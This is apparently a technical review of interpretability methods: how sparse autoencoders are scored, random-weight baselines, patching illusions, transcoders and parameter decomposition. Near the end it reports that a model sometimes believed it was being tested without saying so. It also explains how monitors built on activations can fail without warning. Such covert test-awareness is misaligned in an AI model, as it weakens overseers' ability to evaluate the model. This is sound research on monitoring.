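The choice of text raises a similar problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron's description could predict its activity on ordinary documents but fail on the unusual inputs that safety researchers care about most. The objection applies equally to SAEs and ICA because they also learn from a particular sample of text.

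Fixed axes remove one important choice, the level of detail. In Cammarata's experiments with image models, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that the level of detail depends on the size of the network, not on a dictionary size the analyst picked. A single car neuron is therefore a fact about the network, whereas an SAE with a single car latent might have had ten if the analyst had made it larger.

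But an analyst still has to decide which neurons to look at and what to look for in them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for safety tasks using the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and a translation of their outputs into words. Selecting by the strongest passages has much the same bias as kurtosis, because it favours neurons whose rare, extreme activations share an obvious pattern. A neuron that is moderately active on half of all tokens would be easy to miss, even though its axis did not have to be discovered. With 286,000 neurons needed for one token, an analyst has to rank them somehow, and the quantity used to rank them is another interestingness objective.

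## Do interpretability scores tell real features from imposed ones?

Choosing between dictionaries requires a score, just as ranking neurons does. Because nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers compare SAEs on indirect tests, and the designs that do well replace the others. These tests usually come from *SAEBench* (2025), the collection that Liu and Han used to compare ICA with SAEs.

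### What the tests measure

The simplest score is the share of variance that the reconstruction $\hat h$ explains,

$$1-\frac{E\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{E\|h-E[h]\|_2^2}.$$

A related test feeds the reconstructions back into the network and records how much its predictions get worse.

In automatic explanation, one language model describes a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, and a second model uses the description to predict when the latent is active. In "detection", the second model predicts which passages activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

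Sparse probing trains a classifier on only the few latents that best separate two groups of labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews.

RAVEL tests causal editing, which changes a fact inside the model. Given "Paris is in France", the edit replaces some of the latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model assigns to Paris from France to Japan but leaves the language as French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

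SAEBench also has two removal tests. One is the targeted probe perturbation test that Liu and Han used. The other, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Choosing SAEs by these scores adds a second interestingness objective to the one used in training, which is reconstruction. Reconstruction favours common features that account for a lot of variance. Explanation scores favour patterns that fit in a short description, and Oikarinen (2026) warns in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowd workers might also prefer simple descriptions to complex ones that require expertise. Probing favours concepts that someone has already labelled, such as a text's language or a person's profession, so a feature nobody has thought of can't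 raise a probing score, however much the network uses it.

### Labels that change with the text

The risk of convincing but wrong labels was known before SAEs became popular. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early Google language model. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. Linear combinations of neurons had the same problem.

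The team traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections. If sentences on the same topic lie close together, the ones furthest along a direction will often share a topic, even if the direction is arbitrary. An annotator would see a clear theme that reflects the collection more than the direction. The team advised researchers to test each label on several datasets.

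Newer explanation tests address part of this problem by including weak activations and passages where the latent is off. A label that fits only the strongest examples should then score poorly. But if the test passages come from the same collection as the examples, the score still can't show whether the label holds for text from other sources.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights is a stricter check because it has no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

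| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | The same kind of noise | Random but fixed |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Random but fixed |
| Control | Learned | New noise each time the token appears |

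The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at a time. A version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random networks' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained network's than to the control's.

The control helps show what the explanation score was detecting. It scored poorly even though it kept all the trained weights after the embeddings, while networks with no trained weights scored well. In all the versions that scored well, each token always started with the same vector. That is enough for an SAE to find latents for particular tokens, which are easy to predict.

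One latent in a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" or "Stark Raving Solutions". The language model described it as a latent for nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A person reading the examples would probably have noticed the shared token.

Trained and random networks did not match in small models such as Pythia-70M, where explanation scores were lower for the random networks. This may be because the SAE for Pythia-70M had only 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the one for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144. But the number of latents can't be the whole explanation, since results on Pythia-160M were stable from 12,288 to 98,304 latents.

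Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which training made a clear difference, one on a one-layer transformer and one on chess models. They suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts need not be rare. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful before any network processes it, but a network has to combine the positions of several pieces to detect a knight fork.

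### Measuring abstractness

If random networks mostly produce token detectors, a score should show how far a latent goes beyond single tokens. Heap and colleagues used entropy for this. Let $q_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log q_t,$$

which is zero for a latent that responds to one token and $\log 10$ for one that responds equally to ten.

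Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise like this. The control had high entropy everywhere because its latents fired on unrelated tokens, so entropy alone does not measure abstractness either. The two scores work better together. Some latents in the trained Pythia-6.9B had both high entropy and good explanations, so they responded to many different tokens with something in common. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

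This combination still misses some learned features. A network may learn to track a single token because doing so is useful, and the resulting latent would look like one from a random network. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure and do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

Random networks are also not free of structure. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse. After a random linear layer $W$, the activation is

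$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

so the same sparse code describes it with a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a nonlinearity could even make their inputs look sparser. An SAE that finds token detectors in a random network may therefore be describing its activations correctly. The mistake would be to treat the same detectors in a trained network as evidence of what it learned.

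### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 features active on each input. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and the correct average L0.

| Feature frequencies | Type of SAE | Variance explained | Features recovered |
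|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none |
| All equal | TopK | Not compared here | 99.9% |
| Very unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |
| Very unequal | TopK | About 71% | 43% |

When features had unequal frequencies, the most common were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively common features. The distribution of frequencies implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Recovering 8% of the features is therefore less of a failure than it sounds if the aim is to describe typical inputs, but a serious one if the aim is to find a rare feature, as it often is in safety work.

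The result with equal frequencies is harder to explain away. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, yet TopK recovered nearly all of them from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK's assumption about L0 also fit the data better, since the number of active features varied between inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

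These numbers may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the team's main SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 14. The features were also independent, unlike those in SynthSAEBench, which have hierarchies and correlations. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, with an average similarity of 0.64 to 0.83 between each feature and its closest latent. The other types reached 0.31 to 0.50 while explaining 77% to 89% of the variance. On both kinds of artificial data, then, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features.

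### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach to Heap and colleagues. They kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn, using three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, in which the directions that latents write stay at random values,
- a frozen encoder, in which the directions that latents read stay at random values, and
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each written direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

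Everything else was trainable. The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. In the headline results, the baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

No single baseline produced all three results. The full comparison for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 shows a less even match.

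| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but did worse at probing, especially with five latents. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE at probing but scored only 0.55 on editing, not far above the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing. The frozen encoder was much worse on explanation, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

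Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the cases without a significant difference don't show that the methods were equal. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, which is close to the score for no edit, so a baseline could match them there with almost no effect.

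### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest of the baselines, but it is also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction of the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. If training points $u$ at a feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has about 0.02. Several latents can also point partly at the same feature, so that their contributions to it add up while their random parts mostly cancel.

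Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can exactly match an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$. This is a good argument against exact recovery, but an edit doesn't need an exact match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered variance explained to 0.69 but left the editing score at 0.68. Even under that limit, a latent could have a cosine similarity of 0.31 with a feature, about 15 times the typical random value.

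They chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn most of what they needed for reconstruction before their directions had moved far. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. This shows that reconstruction improves before the directions settle, but not that the directions stay near their random starting points until the end of training.

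Agreement between seeds suggests that many latents in ordinary SAEs move further from their random starts than soft-frozen latents can. If two soft-frozen latents with different random starts both aim at the same feature, their cosine similarity is only about $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Yet Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents in two ordinary SAEs had a partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Seed agreement can therefore distinguish ordinary SAEs from soft-frozen ones where editing cannot. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports measuring seed agreement separately, since its central claim is that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

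### Which scores fall when the whole SAE is random?

If only one half of an SAE is frozen, the other half can adapt to it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ruled this out by testing an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted only to match a trained SAE's L0. Chanin also shuffled the trained SAE's decoder, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction.

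| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Probing, five latents | Explanation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with its decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random, with the same L0 | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE did worse on all six SAEBench scores that Chanin examined, including the three not shown here, so the scores do respond to training. But shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or explanation, because these tests depend only on when latents fire. The frozen-decoder baseline's good probing score therefore shows that an encoder can learn useful latents alongside random decoder directions, but it doesn't measure whether those directions are right.

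The random SAE's probing score is high for a method that has learned nothing. If guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE has about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Probing picks the best latents from thousands, so it benefits from chance, as a search of pure noise would. Suppose 2,304-dimensional data has equal noise in every direction, and two equally common classes are ten standard deviations apart along the best direction. A typical random direction would barely beat guessing, but the best of 73,728 would classify about 68% of cases correctly.

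Chanin also checked the scores against SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Sparse probing ranked SAEs reasonably well by how closely their directions matched the true ones. But SAEs with nearly perfect probing scores can still differ widely in how well they recover the true features. Probing accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

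The removal tests did worse. At its usual setting, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the tests removed 50 or more latents, targeted probe perturbation scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against both tests. This weakens the part of Liu and Han's comparison that relied on targeted probe perturbation, as well as some of the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better.

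Even the better scores are unreliable for comparing similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several scores, including probing with a single latent, a different variant came out best for each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once and compared them on these scores would have chosen a design largely by luck. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but it also separated similar designs poorly.

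### How much a score should change one's mind

A score is evidence for a feature only if real features pass the test more often than imposed ones do. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{imposed}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{imposed})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{imposed})}.$$

About 30% of latents with frozen encoders got an explanation score above 0.7. If 90% of real features would do the same, and the frozen-encoder latents are a fair model of imposed structure, then a score above 0.7 triples the odds that a feature is real. That is useful but far from decisive evidence. A claim that the network learned the feature should instead be tested against a random network, and in the larger Pythia models a score above 0.7 would then barely change the odds.

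The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. A random network tests whether a score reflects the network's learning, while a random SAE tests whether it reflects the SAE's training. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each score separately. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

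Editing comes closest to testing what the network uses, because researchers change the activations and observe the output, but it can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a model's behaviour through a subspace does not guarantee that the subspace holds the feature behind that behaviour.

A low score is also weak evidence that a latent isn't a real feature. The dense latents that seemed to track the current topic in Sun and colleagues' study would get low explanation scores, even though their directions reflect something in the activations. A researcher who kept only latents with good explanations would have discarded them.

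## Can cause-and-effect tests settle what the objective leaves open?

Statistics computed from activations cannot show whether a network uses a direction, and three hidden units are enough to see why. Makelov and colleagues built a network that takes a number $x$, computes three activations and combines them into an output $y$:

$$h=(x,\ 0,\ x),\qquad y = 0\,h_1+2h_2+h_3 = x.$$

The network returns its input. Units $h_1$ and $h_3$ have the same value on every input, so variance, kurtosis and any other score computed only from the activations are the same for both. But only $h_3$ affects the output. Unit $h_2$ has the largest weight, but its activation is always zero, so a search of the activations would never report it.

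Language models also have directions along which activations vary without having any effect. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and a single matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the activations within it don't affect the layer's output. The input text can still create clusters, heavy tails or sparse patterns in the nullspace, and an SAE trained on the neurons' activations could use latents to represent them.

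### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses what an activation represents by changing the activation and observing the output. Ablation removes part of the activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on another input. Steering adds a chosen amount along a direction. The table gives the small network's output for $x=1$, which is 1 when no activation is changed.

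| Intervention | On $h_1$ | On $h_2$ | On $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (set to 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patching (copy from a run with $x=5$) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Steering (add 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ablation replaces the value of one part of a model with another value, such as zero. If this changes the output, the output on that input depended on the part having its original value rather than the replacement. The choice of replacement matters because a value of zero may never occur in normal operation. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because a part can look useless even though the model relies on it. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when a researcher ablates a component.

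Patching uses values the network really produces. To find out which component supplies the Eiffel Tower's location, a researcher can run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and copy in one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

Steering shows only that later layers respond to a direction. Adding 1 to $h_2$ triples the small network's output, even though the network never activates that unit on its own.

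### A patch that opens a dormant path

Researchers can also patch a single direction. If $v$ is a unit vector, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B+\big(v^\top h_A-v^\top h_B\big)\,v.$$

In the small network, we can patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, from $x=5$ into $x=1$. The projections onto $v$ are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$. This gives $(3,2,1)$ and an output of $2\cdot2+1=5$. Patching $v$ therefore works as well as patching $h_3$, even though patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output.

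The patch takes information from the variation in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to change $h_2$, which affects the output but is normally constant. This switches on a dormant path by creating the activation $(3,2,1)$, which no input could produce. An analyst who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the network represents $x$ along $v$.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced part of this ability to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. The team searched that MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching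 it changes the output as intended. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where 100% means the preference is gone and more than 100% means it has reversed.

| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
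| Its nullspace part alone | 0% | 0% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole layer also copies the MLP direction, yet it slightly strengthened the right answer. The large effect appears only when the patch changes that direction and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found the residual stream direction much more faithful, so their criticism doesn't apply to every such search. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights. This could explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

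Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". To test for an illusion, one removes the nullspace part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to $h_3$, the direction that carries the signal by construction. The part of $(0,0,1)$ outside the nullspace is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. $h_3$ therefore keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test. The supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% by the same calculation.

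However, this calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector, and the patching formula requires a vector of length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger. In this network it removes the loss entirely for both directions, because the part of any vector outside the nullspace is parallel to the output weights $(0,2,1)$. With or without rescaling, the test can't pick out $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in such a simple network, since rotating the hidden layer can give the illusory direction the role of $h_3$.

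In GPT-2 the part outside the nullspace has 768 dimensions, so the test can tell directions apart there. Wu and colleagues object instead that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so three such patches together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues are right that natural activations need not avoid the nullspace, and a large nullspace part doesn't prove an error. But the comparison with the whole-layer patch is hard to dismiss, and it is easy to make. It is a warning sign when one direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it.

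### Latents without a fixed effect

A latent can affect the output on every input, but in a different way each time. Hoang measured this by running Gemma-2-2B twice on each prompt, once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation and once with the same reconstruction minus one latent. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so any difference between their outputs comes from the latent alone. If the latent has strength $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, removing it always changes the activation by $-z_jd_j$, but the resulting change in the model's output scores can point in any direction because later layers combine $d_j$ with the rest of the context.

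The study compared latents from three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents. Some were "value-like", chosen because they helped edit a city's country. Others were "pointer-like", chosen because they were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern. Removing all the pointer-like latents for a task reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, and always by more than removing the same number of similarly active latents. In one task, the model had to find a trigger in the prompt and give the label attached to it. Removing nine pointer-like TopK latents lowered accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched controls lowered it to 93.6%. The gap was much smaller for ReLU latents on the copying task, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the pointer-like latents and 98.3% after removing the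 controls.

Hoang then tested whether each latent's effects pointed the same way across contexts. They did for only 3 of the 239 pointer-like latents, counting a latent once for each task that selected it. Among value-like latents with enough data, they did for 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in TopK and 6 of 1,750 in Matryoshka. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents had effects confined, or nearly confined, to a few dimensions.

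This inconsistency is expected if the pointer-like latents are working. A latent that helps copy a word must raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can't have a fixed direction in the output. Its effect might be more consistent earlier in the model, for example on where the model attends, but measuring only the final scores would miss that. The result counts against using such latents as steering vectors, but it isn't evidence that they have no consistent role.

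### Training on the output or on a layer's job

Instead of testing latents afterwards, researchers can put their effects into the training objective. An output-preserving SAE inserts its reconstruction $\hat h$ into the network and compares the network's predictions $f$ with the originals:

$$E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(\hat h)\big)+\lambda\|z\|_1\big].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions. Training no longer assigns latents to directions that later layers don't use, however much the activations vary along them, but it can assign one to a small change that affects the predictions.

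The three-unit network shows that preserving the output doesn't determine which direction an SAE learns. Suppose that $x$ is positive, the SAE has one latent, and squared error in $y$ replaces the divergence. An ordinary SAE would learn the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, which includes the useless $h_1$. An output-preserving SAE could write $x$ into $h_3$, with an L1 penalty of $\lambda x$, or $x/2$ into the dormant $h_2$, which gives the same output for half the penalty. The direction with the smallest penalty, $0.45\lambda x$, is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and four-fifths of its squared length lies in $h_2$. The objective relies on the assumption that a reconstruction with the right output produces it in the same way as the network, but here the sparsity penalty favours a different way. In deeper networks, also penalising errors in later activations can limit this problem.

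A transcoder replaces a layer's computation instead of its activations. It reads the input $h$ of an MLP layer $M$ and learns to predict the layer's output with a few active latents:

$$E\big[\|M(h)-Dz(h)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z(h)\|_1\big].$$

A layer's output can match on all the training data while the transcoder computes it differently. In the example of three colours and three shapes, suppose that the layer adds one vector for the colour and one for the shape. A transcoder could still use the nine coloured-shape latents, with

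$$z_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(c_i+s_j-1),$$

where $c_i$ and $s_j$ are 1 if the colour or shape is present and 0 otherwise. Exactly one latent is active on each training input, and the output is perfect. If an input has a colour but no shape, however, the layer still writes the colour's vector, while every latent in the transcoder stays at zero.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it imitates, so it can compute things the original layer cannot. Researchers therefore need some idea of the form of the layer's computation before they choose the replacement.

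### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a replacement network by dividing up the network's own weights. Braun and colleagues proposed it in 2025 with three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed on any input (minimality), and each should be simple. In their version every part was as large as the whole network, which made the method expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix $W$ into pieces of the form $u_cv_c^\top$, which read along one direction and write along another. Its faithfulness loss is the average squared entry of

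$$W-\sum_c u_cv_c^\top.$$

A matrix can have more pieces than its size seems to allow. Suppose three features are stored in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The matrix that stores them has three columns, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and splits into three pieces, each of which reads one feature and writes its column. When only the first feature is on, the other two pieces read zero, so removing them changes nothing. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, needs only two pieces in total, but at least two of the three features would each require both. Minimality therefore favours the split into three, which matches how the features are stored.

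Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the method up to a language model. A separate network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece for each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1,$$

and requires the model's predictions to stay the same. An essential piece always stays on, while one with zero importance can take any strength from 0 to 1. Some values of $r_c$ are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Leaving out the weights on each term, the full loss is

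$$E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{masked})\big]+\sum_c g_c^{\,p}+\text{frequency penalty}+\text{remainder}.$$

The sum, averaged over tokens, rewards using few pieces, and the last term keeps small whatever part of the weights the pieces don't cover.

The adversary is there because switching off all the unimportant parts is too weak a test. For each training input, one could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right answer and declare it the only important part on that input. The decomposition would pass the test, but it would be a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the network works. This trick fails if the adversary can switch the unimportant parts back on in any combination, because parts invented for other inputs would spoil the answer.

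The target model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Its decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were important for an average token. Keeping only those pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With random masks the loss was 2.84. The team changed the model's predictions of emoticons as intended by changing what a single piece writes.

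The decomposition did much worse against a strong adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320, although the adversary could weaken only pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces into a large effect. They also don't know how much robustness is enough.

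Their method needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same prediction loss when each was trained in its usual way. This advantage disappeared when the team matched the training objectives, but transcoders trained on the final output did worse when test conditions differed from training conditions. Parameter decomposition still assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights and that only a few operate at a time. It also needs a measure of simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that no principled, general one exists.

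### Networks with a known mechanism

When a network's designer knows its mechanism, each method can be checked directly against it. The three-unit network is designed so that the signal passes through $h_3$, and the objectives can be worked out by hand.

| Method | Result in the three-unit network |
|---|---|
| PCA or an ordinary SAE | $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, half of it in a unit with no effect |
| Output-preserving SAE with an L1 penalty | $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, mostly in a dormant unit |
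| Search for a direction that passes the patching test | Any direction on a continuous curve, including $h_3$ |
| Transcoder from $x$ to $y$ | One latent that copies $x$, with no reference to the hidden units |
| Parameter decomposition | No preference between keeping $(0,2,1)$ whole and separating the unused weight from the used one |

The curve in the third row consists of all unit vectors $v$ that satisfy

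$$(v_1+v_3)(2v_2+v_3)=1.$$

They all turn an output of $x$ into exactly the intended $x'$, so patching between inputs cannot distinguish them. Picking one requires a further assumption, as the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes do.

Parameter decomposition has done better on richer examples. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it can recover known mechanisms that overlap in superposition, span several dimensions or don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. Other researchers applied it to a small transformer trained on an artificial pattern-continuation task and found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern.

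They also describe a design in which it would go wrong, with 64 circuits in layers of width 21 and only one circuit active at a time. In each layer, groups of eight circuits share a source or a target, so all eight fit into a single piece of the form $uv^\top$. One piece is then active whether or not the method separates the eight, so minimality doesn't favor separating them. The frequency penalty is meant to fix this. For a fully important piece used $F$ times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $F\log_2(1+F)$, so splitting a piece used 800 times into eight used 100 times each lowers the penalty by 31%. The method needed this extra assumption to get the right answer, and other designs may need assumptions that nobody has thought of yet.

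Even a small logic problem can have many explanations. Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If a network computes it with two intermediate logic gates and a third that combines their results, there are 4,096 ways to choose the gates, and 168 of them give the right answer on every input. Intervening on the gates could rule out most of these 168. In a neural network, though, an analyst first has to decide which activations count as a gate, and an explanation ruled out under one choice may survive under another. In small networks, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that passed the same causal tests.

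*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of randomly initialised neural networks. Random weights still affect the output, so ablating some parts will change it more than ablating others, and a search will find the parts with the largest effects. The paper compares the field's position to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

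### What useful tools show

Two large interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with empirical measures of progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss problems. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into words already support Anthropic's production monitors, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

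*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a text description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The team confirmed its findings with other methods, which matters because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and any description the second model can decode could satisfy the objective.

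A tool can be useful for monitoring without identifying a mechanism. In the three-unit network, a monitor that reads $h_1$ would report $x$ perfectly, although the network does not use $h_1$. Further training could change $h_1$ without affecting any output, and the monitor would then fail without warning. A signal that was informative on past cases may stop being informative, depending on why it was correlated with the behaviour.

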